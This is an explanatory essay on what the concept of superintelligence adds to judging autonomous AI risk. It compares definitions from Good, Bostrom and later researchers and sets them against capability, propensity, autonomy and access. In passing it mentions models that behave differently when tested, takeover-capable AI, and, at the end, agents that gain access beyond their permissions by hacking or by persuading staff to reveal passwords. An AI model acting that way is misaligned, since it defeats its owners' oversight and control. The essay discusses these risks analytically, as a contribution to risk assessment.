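# What the Concept of Superintelligence Adds to Judging the Risks of Autonomous AI Systems

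## The question and the terms it needs

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. People use the word both to warn about AI and to promote it. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an autonomous system can also ask plainer questions about what it can do, what it tends to do, and what it has access to. If they have good answers, what more do they learn from hearing that the system is, or soon will be, superintelligent?

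The British mathematician Irving John Good gave an early and fairly exact definition of the idea in 1965. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It defines this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The paper also forecasts, in a passage collected by organism.earth, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably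 than not arrive within the twentieth century.

That argument requires only one of "all the intellectual activities", skill at designing machines. A system with that skill and no skill at poetry could start the same process. Good also wrote that the machine is the last invention people need make provided that it is "docile enough". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many shorter quotations omit it. Docility concerns what a machine tends to do, which the definition does not cover.

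The modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Müller and Bostrom (2016) repeat it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describing a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes people's cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offered the definition tentatively, and, as *AI as IA* (2025) points out, it leaves open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would have experiences. Rival definitions set the human standard or the required breadth differently, but their core is still a comparison with people across nearly everything.

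The question became more pressing in 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by pursuing superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In the same report, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responds that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. They disagree about how close superintelligence is, while other critics object to the word itself. An ITWeb columnist argues that it collapses distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased, and that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without being superintelligent. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'* objects that buyers need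 to know how well a product works, where it makes mistakes and which of its output a person should review, and that the word gives them none of this information.

### What a bakery should know about its bookkeeper

Testing that complaint requires a few terms, and the example of a small business can show how they differ. A bakery might hand its bills to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out a multi-step task with little human oversight. The agent would read invoices, check them against deliveries and pay the suppliers.

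A system's *task-level capability* is how well it performs a specified task under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the measurement, because the bakery's agent might match 98 out of 100 typed invoices to the right delivery but only 80 out of 100 handwritten ones. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses much the same notion, what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", because intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a more philosophical account from earlier work, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The two accounts can give different results. The agent may be able to spot a forged invoice but never do so because nobody told it to look, and a careless test will then miss the ability.

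The *capability profile* is the full set of these task-level capabilities. The agent might be flawless at arithmetic, decent at writing polite letters, and bad at noticing when new bank details come from a fraudster posing as a supplier. Profiles can be very uneven. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess far better than most people but could do nothing else.

*Propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. An agent that receives an invoice with no matching delivery can pay it, query it or invent an explanation, and its owner wants to know which it usually does. More capability consistently improves results, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains. An agent with too little caution pays a fraudulent invoice, while one with too much queries the owner about even routine purchases.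 *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, instead of the single difficulty level used in an ordinary ability test, and uses the system's responses to estimate its position on the scale.

Superintelligence is defined as exceeding people, which makes sense for a capability such as arithmetic but much less sense for a propensity such as caution, since a system more cautious than every accountant is not necessarily a better one. The definition therefore covers capability and leaves propensity open, which is why Good had to add the condition that the machine be "docile."

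*Autonomy* is how far the system acts towards a goal without a human directing or approving each step. The agent has more autonomy if it sends payments itself than if it drafts them for the owner to sign. *Access* covers the accounts, tools and information the system can use, such as the bank login and the email account, and how much it is allowed to spend.

*Power* is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on resources, permissions and opponents as well as skill. An agent that can only read the bank statement, and has no way round that restriction, cannot move money however good it is at bookkeeping. A mediocre agent with the owner's full credentials can quickly empty the account if the bank has no fraud desk.

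Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same distinction between capability, autonomy and access when they analyse much larger dangers, and reject the inference that a more capable system is simply more dangerous. They note that people can also do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. Regulators have begun to make similar distinctions. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models has developers consider propensities and "affordances", such as the degree of human oversight, as well as capabilities.

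### Three ways the concept could earn its place

Whether a system is superintelligent depends on how its performance compares with that of people. Someone who had the system's complete capability profile and human results on the same tasks could work out whether it qualifies, so the label would summarise facts they already had.

But nobody has a complete profile, because developers test only a sample of tasks, under conditions they choose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and more than 100 contributors, 2026) reports that unexpected capabilities, tendencies and limitations often become known only after release, and that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In practice, "the profile" means the part that has been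 measured, and a decision-maker might still learn something about the rest from a broader concept.

It could do so by changing the best action while the measured profile stays fixed. Suppose two systems have identical test results, observed tendencies and permissions. The concept is decision-relevant if learning that one of them is superintelligent would lead a sensible owner to treat it differently from the other. The test is fair only if the profile is fixed. Otherwise, a warning based on a measured skill, such as breaking into computers, would look like a warning about superintelligence.

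The concept could also predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested. The bakery's owner has watched the agent handle invoices and wonders whether it could negotiate a lease. Testers already make small inferences of this kind. In the approach that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes, a capability is a hidden property of the system that predicts success across tasks, once one knows how demanding each task is. Superintelligence would stretch the inference to nearly every task at once, and that works only if abilities rise together. Bostrom was careful on this very point. When Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they thought it unclear whether intelligence can be compared as "more" or "less" along a single dimension, and they avoided the phrase "human-level". They asked instead about machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical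 human. (One expert still wrote back to object that they could not say what a typical human is.)

A concept can be useful, finally, because it gives people a line on which to coordinate. A voting age works because everyone can see when a person has reached it, even though nobody becomes a better judge of politicians on their eighteenth birthday. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has gathered more than 133,000 signatures for a statement against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. A real advantage of the word is that the signatories could use it without settling which test results should frighten them. Their number is weaker evidence that they would agree on when a particular system had crossed the line, and a voting age would be little use if people could not agree on anyone's date of birth.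 The word also marks a boundary only if it excludes some AI systems, which it does not do when it simply replaces "artificial intelligence". In the autumn of 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to make that replacement, using "super intelligence", and Tom's Guide reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk took up the new term on their companies' earnings calls.

### What the answer would be worth

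Decision theorists can quantify the first kind of usefulness. They define the value of a piece of information as the expected result of choosing after learning it, minus the expected result of choosing without it. The numbers here are invented.

A company has tested a system and must decide whether to deploy it. Deployment always brings a benefit of 10, a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and holding the system back is worth 0. Given everything it has measured, the company puts the chance of disaster at 5% if the system is superintelligent and 0.2% if it is not. It thinks there is a 6.25% chance that the system is superintelligent.

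The overall chance of disaster is then 0.0625 × 5% + 0.9375 × 0.2% = 0.5%. The expected loss from disaster is 5, so deployment is worth 10 − 5 = 5. This is better than holding back, so the company deploys.

Now suppose the company learns whether the system is superintelligent before deciding whether to deploy it. If it is, deployment is worth 10 − 50 = −40, so the company holds it back and gets 0. If it is not, the company deploys it and gets 10 − 2 = 8. The expected value before learning the answer is therefore 0.0625 × 0 + 0.9375 × 8 = 7.5, up from 5, so the answer is worth 2.5. All of the gain comes from the one case in sixteen where the company would otherwise have deployed the system at a loss of 40.

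A perfect answer is hard to get, so suppose the company instead hires an assessor who is right 80% of the time, whether or not the system is superintelligent. A verdict of "superintelligent" then raises the estimated chance of disaster to about 1.2%, which is enough to stop deployment. But most such verdicts are false alarms, and each one makes the company give up a good product. The assessor's opinion is therefore worth only 0.5, and at 75% accuracy it would be worth nothing. Even 75% may be optimistic, because experts define superintelligence in different ways and no standard test detects it.

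Even a perfect answer about the label doesn't help if it can't move the estimated chance of disaster across 1%, the point at which the company breaks even, since 1% of 1,000 is 10. Throughout the table, the overall risk stays at 0.5%, while the amount of it that depends on the label varies.

| What the measured profile leaves open | Risk if superintelligent | Risk if not | Value without the answer | Value with the answer | Worth of the answer |
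|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large difference in risk | 5% | 0.2% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| A small difference in risk | 0.8% | 0.48% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| No difference in risk | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, a superintelligent system is two thirds more dangerous, but the company should still deploy it. In the bottom row, the profile and what the company knows about the system's tendencies and access already determine the risk, so P(disaster | profile, label) = P(disaster | profile). The company would therefore deploy the same system on the same terms whether or not the label applied.

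## How superintelligence has been defined

The assessor would have to decide what counts as superintelligent before giving the company a verdict. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The humans in this comparison might be typical adults, the best specialist in each field, or a whole institute of specialists working together. "Virtually all" allows some exceptions, but the definition doesn't specify how many, or how large a margin counts as "greatly". It also sets no limits on time, money or computing power, although a system that needs a data centre and a month to outperform an accountant differs from one that can do it on a laptop in an hour. Later definitions settle these four points differently, so the same system can meet one definition but not another.

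### Bostrom's three forms and six superpowers

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain running ten thousand times as fast as a biological one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists today across many general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

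The forms suit different work. Speed helps when thinking is the slow part of a task, and much less when the task involves waiting for a cell culture to grow. A collective does best on work that divides into parts. Bostrom held that each form could eventually build the other two, so that in the long run all three could achieve the same things. This helps little when someone has to decide now what to do with a system that has only one of them.

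Later in the book, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower if it is good enough at the corresponding task, and a full superintelligence has all six. Bostrom argues that a system could use intelligence amplification to acquire the rest, but leaves open whether a system might have some superpowers and lack the others for a long time.

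The list divides the concept into six separate capabilities. Testers can check whether a system can break into computers without taking a view on whether it is superintelligent. Once they know that it can, calling it superintelligent adds only the expectation that it has the other five capabilities or will develop them.

### Which people, and how many tasks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single word with a grid. One axis is performance, measured against adults who already have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, and "Expert" means at least the 90th. In the version of the grid given in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and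 System 2 Fusion* (2024), the next level starts at the 99th percentile, and the top level, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans.

The other dimension is generality, which distinguishes narrow systems that handle one clearly defined task or set of tasks from general systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Only a system that is both general and superhuman is called artificial superintelligence.

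To reach a level as a general system, an AI has to perform at that level on most tasks, which is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all". Read literally, a system could qualify for the top level by beating everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks while doing the rest badly. The grid also doesn't measure how far a system outperforms people, because percentiles stop at 100. A program that barely beats the world's best translator gets the same grade as one that is far better than any human translator.

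Nobody can yet apply the grid strictly because that would require a standard set of tasks, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They informally rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple programming but "Emerging", the lowest grade for an AI, at most other tasks, so the chatbots' overall grade was Emerging. They recommended that developers publish the full mix of levels along with the overall grade, so that users would know how uneven the performance was.

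The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is stricter about breadth. Its introductory paragraph describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the sentence that people sign calls for a prohibition on superintelligence without defining it. "All humans" might mean each person individually or everyone working together, which are very different standards. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count". His example is a clear case of superintelligence, but it doesn't establish the minimum capability required.

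In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has every tool available to a person who works remotely. A profile of the system's abilities would leave out these tools because they are a matter of access, but someone judging its risks would want to know about them.

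One author may call a system AGI that another calls superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes "full" AGI as already having the combined abilities of a large collection of top experts, and uses "superintelligence" for anything more capable. Most other authors would start using the word at a much lower level of capability.

Some authors drop the requirement of breadth altogether. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's definition and then applies the word to cybersecurity alone. It argues that security work spans so many kinds of device and industry, from phones to robots, that no person can cover them all. That is fair, but medicine and law are also too large for one person. If every such field can have its own superintelligence, the word means "superhuman at something" and could apply even to a pocket calculator, which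 does arithmetic better than any person.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that testers could never finish a checklist of skills, because the number of possible skills is unlimited. The paper proposes judging a system by how quickly it adapts to a new task. It considers human performance a poor target, although its own definition requires a system to be able to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Learning speed is missing from a capability profile, which records what a system can do today. If two bookkeeping agents have identical scores but only one could learn tax law within a few days, they are not equally capable. But testers can measure learning speed under stated conditions and add it to the profile.

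### How large a lead

"Greatly" is the hardest word in Bostrom's definition to quantify. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress by a small research group, defines a superintelligent system as one that, on virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional.

To measure the lead, the forecasters imagine that the process that produced the profession could supply endless people. They ask how rare a person with the AI's skill would be, and convert that rarity into standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. Suppose the best real expert is 4 standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 30,000. The AI must then be 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 standard deviations above the median. About one person in 6 × 10³² would be that skilled, and that number of people is some 70 billion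 trillion times today's world population.

The number is exact, but no human performance lies anywhere near it, so the threshold depends entirely on the assumption that skill follows a bell curve far beyond the last person anyone has measured. The choice of scale matters too. An earlier forecast from the same group, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used the same phrase, "2x", but for AI researchers it counted in doublings. If the best researcher is worth eight times the median one, the gap is three doublings. Twice that gap is six, which makes the AI 64 times as good as the best researcher. (Their wording also allows "two doublings more", which would be five, or 32 times.)

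The newer forecast is unusually clear about resources. Its test is whether the system, if it arrived today with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level of skill. It also includes a lower grade, for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines the median professional as the middle-ranked performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the bar would be lower in professions that are small or weak.

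Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, defines the lead statistically instead. The scale runs from fixed scripts at level 0 to superintelligence at level 5, with AGI at level 4. At level 5 the system must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks, under the same constraints and price limits. It does so if its average lead is large enough compared with the uncertainty in the test:

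m = (system's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s / √n) ≥ 2

In this condition, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s measures how much the gap between the system's and the experts' scores varies from task to task. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and s = 0.2. With 25 tasks, the uncertainty s/√n is 0.04, so the system needs an average lead of 0.08. With 10,000 tasks, the uncertainty is 0.002, and a lead of 0.004 is enough. A longer test therefore lets a smaller lead count as superhuman. Meeting the condition shows that the system is better than the experts, but not that it is "greatly" better.

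Chojecki also requires that the system's overall score has risen substantially since it reached AGI, and that the system keeps improving itself at a rate that holds steady or rises in most task families. These conditions exclude a system that outperforms everyone at everything but never modifies itself, which Bostrom's definition would include. Chojecki has tested the scale only in synthetic experiments.

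The scale at least gives an assessor a procedure, though somebody first has to choose the tasks, score both sides and set the cut-offs.

### A score without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence without referring to people at all. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer could set:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

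The symbols are as follows:

- π is the agent, in the form of a rule that picks its next action from everything it has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a maze, a card game or a simulated market.
- Σ_μ adds up the results over all computable environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
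- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the average.
- Υ(π), the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's final score.

Simpler environments have more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the total is finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

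Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score and named it AIXI. No computer can run AIXI. Nor can any computer calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out a real system's exact score. The formula also ranks agents on a single scale without marking where superintelligence begins.

A deeper objection is that the length of the "shortest program" depends on the language it is written in. Formally, it depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length allows one machine to run another's programs. This constant hardly matters in much of computer science, but it can matter in the Legg–Hutter formula, where complexity is an exponent and 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by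 about a million.

An example with two environments, a maze and a card game, shows the effect. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing at cards, and another does the reverse. If the maze takes 10 bits on one machine and the card game takes 20, the maze agent scores about 0.001 and the card player about 0.000001. On a second machine, where the maze takes 20 bits and the card game 10, the card player scores about a thousand times higher than the maze agent, although neither agent has changed.

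In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that if AIXI is left unchanged and the scores are computed with a suitably chosen machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the shortest programs on the chosen machine describe worlds that reward exactly that policy and punish every departure from it.

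A defender could reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and that sensible programming languages agree well enough about what is simple. But "sensible" is hard to define. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines that need just a short translator to and from some reference machine, and points out that somebody must then choose the reference machine. Once the weights are fixed, the formula does give general intelligence an exact meaning. However, the weights determine how much each task matters, and Bostrom left that same judgement to the reader with the words "of interest".

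### What each side may use

The most detailed recent account is *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mainly at Google DeepMind by fourteen people, including Legg and Hutter. It uses the Legg–Hutter score loosely, to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, but returns to comparisons with people to mark places on that continuum. It defines AGI as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as exceeding large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

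They then specify that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning of 2010, and that it should be faster by a factor of perhaps ten or more. With 30,000 experts and a factor of ten, the ASI would have about one year to outperform 300,000 years of expert work.

The 2010 date deals with a problem that most definitions ignore. Better tools make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Limiting them to 2010 technology rules this out. It also makes the test impossible to run, since nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and remove everything they have learnt since then. An assessor would have to guess how the experts would perform, perhaps from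 what whole research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020. The definition limits the number of experts, their time and their technology, but not the computing power of the AI, which may consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people working with AI might still contribute something long after the AI had overtaken them. It also invites the mistaken conclusion that people would no longer matter, when people would still be needed to get something from the system that people find worthwhile.

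The second reason is a worry about how readers would interpret the definition, not an objection to the definition itself. The rejected version also has a practical advantage, because a company can run a system on the same tasks with and without expert help and compare the results, which is far easier than recreating the conditions of 2010.

According to Genewein and colleagues, a system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, since no single person is an expert in everything. Some writers on AI risk want to reserve the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. They have noticed people using "superintelligence" for systems that are brilliant at some programming tasks and erratic elsewhere, and they think a clumsier phrase is less likely to lose its meaning. They also believe that people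 might be able to control a moderately superintelligent system, but that an overwhelmingly superintelligent one would probably be fatal unless its goals were very nearly right.

Critics of the phrase answer that an AI could overwhelm a poorly defended humanity without being cleverer than all of it, and some prefer the term "takeover-capable AI". Supporters accept that defences matter and think the word "overwhelming" should reflect them. On that reading, whether a system is overwhelming depends partly on the world around it, so a society could make a system less overwhelming by improving its own security, without changing the system.

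### Three test cases

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than people can, and does nothing else. The million copies of a human-level system are a thought experiment, but companies already run many copies of a single model at once. The last case is a real one from September 2026, when about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to settle a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. "Not shown" in the table means that the case covers too few tasks for a verdict.

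| Definition | AlphaFold | A million human-level copies | The Navier–Stokes agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, collective form | No | Yes, if organised well enough | Not shown |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman but narrow | Depends on whether they count as one system | Not shown |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Perhaps against each person, no against everyone together | Not shown |
| AI Futures Project | No | Probably not, because copies add little skill | Not shown |
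| Chojecki | No | Only if they beat expert teams at the same cost and keep improving | Not shown |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Enough labour, doubtful skill | Not shown |
| "Human obsolescence" | No | No, because experts would still add something | No, if the researchers' guidance helped |
| *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, applied to other fields | Yes, for protein shapes | Depends on the field | Arguably, for mathematics |
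| "Overwhelming superintelligence" | No | Probably not | No |

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not count as superintelligent under definitions that require breadth, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name. Its narrowness does not make it less useful to a drug company that wants those structures.

The definitions disagree more sharply about the million copies. At human speed, the copies do a million years of work every year, over three times the 300,000 years available to the experts in Genewein and colleagues' comparison. But "human-level" there means the level of the median human. A million people of median ability can process a huge number of insurance claims but may still not produce a proof that none of them could follow. Identical copies are also likely to have the same blind spots. On the other hand, software copies can pool what they learn far faster than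 people can, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks anyway.

A profile of one copy of a system would miss what many copies could do together. The copy's test results are the same whether its owner runs one or a million, but a million copies could flood a court with filings or search a country's software for flaws. A definition that treats the collective as a single system accounts for this difference. A system description that stated the number of copies would too, and the owner could work out that number from the computing bill.

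Mathematicians had asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages before reaching the solution, and that another model then took 17 hours to convert the proof into a form a computer could check. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of continuous work, a tiny fraction of what Genewein and colleagues' experts would have.

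On this one problem, the agents may well have passed that test. The question had been open for about 90 years, and mathematicians didn't answer it between 2010 and 2020, although far fewer than tens of thousands of them were working on it together. But the agents had help that the experts of 2010 would have lacked. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the solution relied heavily on a method that Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced in a 2021 doctoral thesis and developed with Diego Córdoba. The method builds the runaway flow from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. Córdoba recalled that ten years earlier nobody had believed such a singularity existed. Under the definition, the people can't use anything from after 2010, but it's unclear whether the same limit applies to the machine.

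People also steered the agents. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others, and they switched to a newer version of the model partway through. Because the researchers were part of what solved the problem, the result cannot show what the agents would have done alone.

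Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using AI, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

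Neither the mathematics nor the dispute shows how the same model would handle a lease negotiation or a hospital rota, so most of the last column reads "not shown". Genewein and colleagues list the run among the achievements of today's AI but still treat superintelligence as a future development.

They also expect such runs to become cheap. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. Genewein and colleagues consider it a conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold fall each year, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $1,000 in 2032. The agents would be no cleverer, but the lower cost could help a system qualify under Chojecki's price limits or within the company-sized resources that the AI Futures Project allows. Most of the other definitions in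 the table don't include cost, even though vastly more people could afford to run 10,000 such agents if the cost fell this far.

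## The objection that power, not intelligence, is what matters

All of these definitions are based on how well a system performs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think this is the wrong focus. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change the world much as electricity and the internet did, over decades and with people in charge. They say the words "intelligence" and "superintelligence" have made it harder to reason clearly about advanced AI.

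They argue that intelligence is too ill-defined to rank different kinds of mind and doesn't lie on a single scale. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment. People have always gained power from their tools, and AI is one more tool. They conclude that the analysis should focus on how people keep control of AI, and that a system's intelligence matters only so far as it affects that control.

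Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. They also expect adoption to be slow, but the argument about power doesn't depend on that.

### Larger than a human

Charts of intelligence often place animals and people on a rising line, with AI about to pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence, especially when people compare species, is "not well defined, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, raises a similar objection to the usual progression from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell offers some evidence in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but an AI system can do very well on one problem and fail on a nearly identical one. When researchers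 at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems in 2025, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were a bit small, every model they tested did substantially worse.

The best-known reply is a parody, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* borrows from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. It uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. In the parody, "larger" is too unclear to settle whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person. Weight is a doubtful measure too, given hot-air balloons and the fact that a black hole a millimetre across can have the mass of a planet. And because a person standing on top of a train is larger than either alone, perhaps what matters is how machines augment human size.

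Even so, a jumbo jet is larger than a human, and the AI Futures Project thinks intelligence can be compared in the same way. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that difference would make poor predictions about both.

The jet is clearly larger than a person because it is greater in length, width, height, mass and volume, so nobody has to choose between these measures. The snake is longer than a person but narrower, so whether it is larger depends on which measure one cares about. Comparisons across many dimensions are safe when one side leads on nearly all of them, as Bostrom's "virtually all domains" requires. The parody is therefore a good answer to the charge that superintelligence is meaningless. It is less helpful for today's AI systems, because one that can help settle a famous mathematical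 problem and still misread a supplier's email is more like the snake.

The parody also does not address the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Even if one creature is far cleverer than another, we need a separate reason to think it will get its way. Blue whales are much larger than people, yet people nearly wiped them out. Mozart's genius did not put him in charge of Salzburg, where he worked for the archbishop until the archbishop's steward dismissed him in 1781.

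### How ability turns into power

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), from the Substack newsletter oliviahelens, responds to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people in the world are not the smartest. It argues that powerful people can't do much to raise their own intelligence, so they hire intelligent people, such as physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because a person also needs courage and goals. The essay adds that a computer doesn't need courage, that people will give it goals, and that it can hire both people and other AIs.

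This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than it sounds. In their own causal chain, rising capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. People can intervene at either step, by stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power or by trying to make sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests, which is the aim of alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly trust in restricting power, and they think that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on it too early.

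Narayanan and Kapoor suggest methods from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset limit. Auditors check it periodically, monitors watch for unusual behaviour, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. A bakery could give its bookkeeping agent a separate account with a weekly limit, and have the bank hold each payment for a day. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that a person approve every action, because they think this either loses the benefit of automation or leads the person to approve actions without checking them.

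All of these measures assume that a system has only the access its owner gave it. If that holds, the owner can judge the system by assessing its capabilities, tendencies and permissions separately. But some abilities can expand a system's access. An agent that finds a flaw in the bank's software or talks an employee into sharing a password has more access than its owner gave it. Ability and power are still distinct in these cases, but the owner can no longer treat permissions as a fixed limit on what the system can do with its abilities.

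Hacking and persuasion, both on Bostrom's list of superpowers, are the most direct ways for a system to gain power beyond what it was given. An owner who learns that a system is a superb hacker has good reason to doubt that its permissions will limit it, whatever its other abilities.

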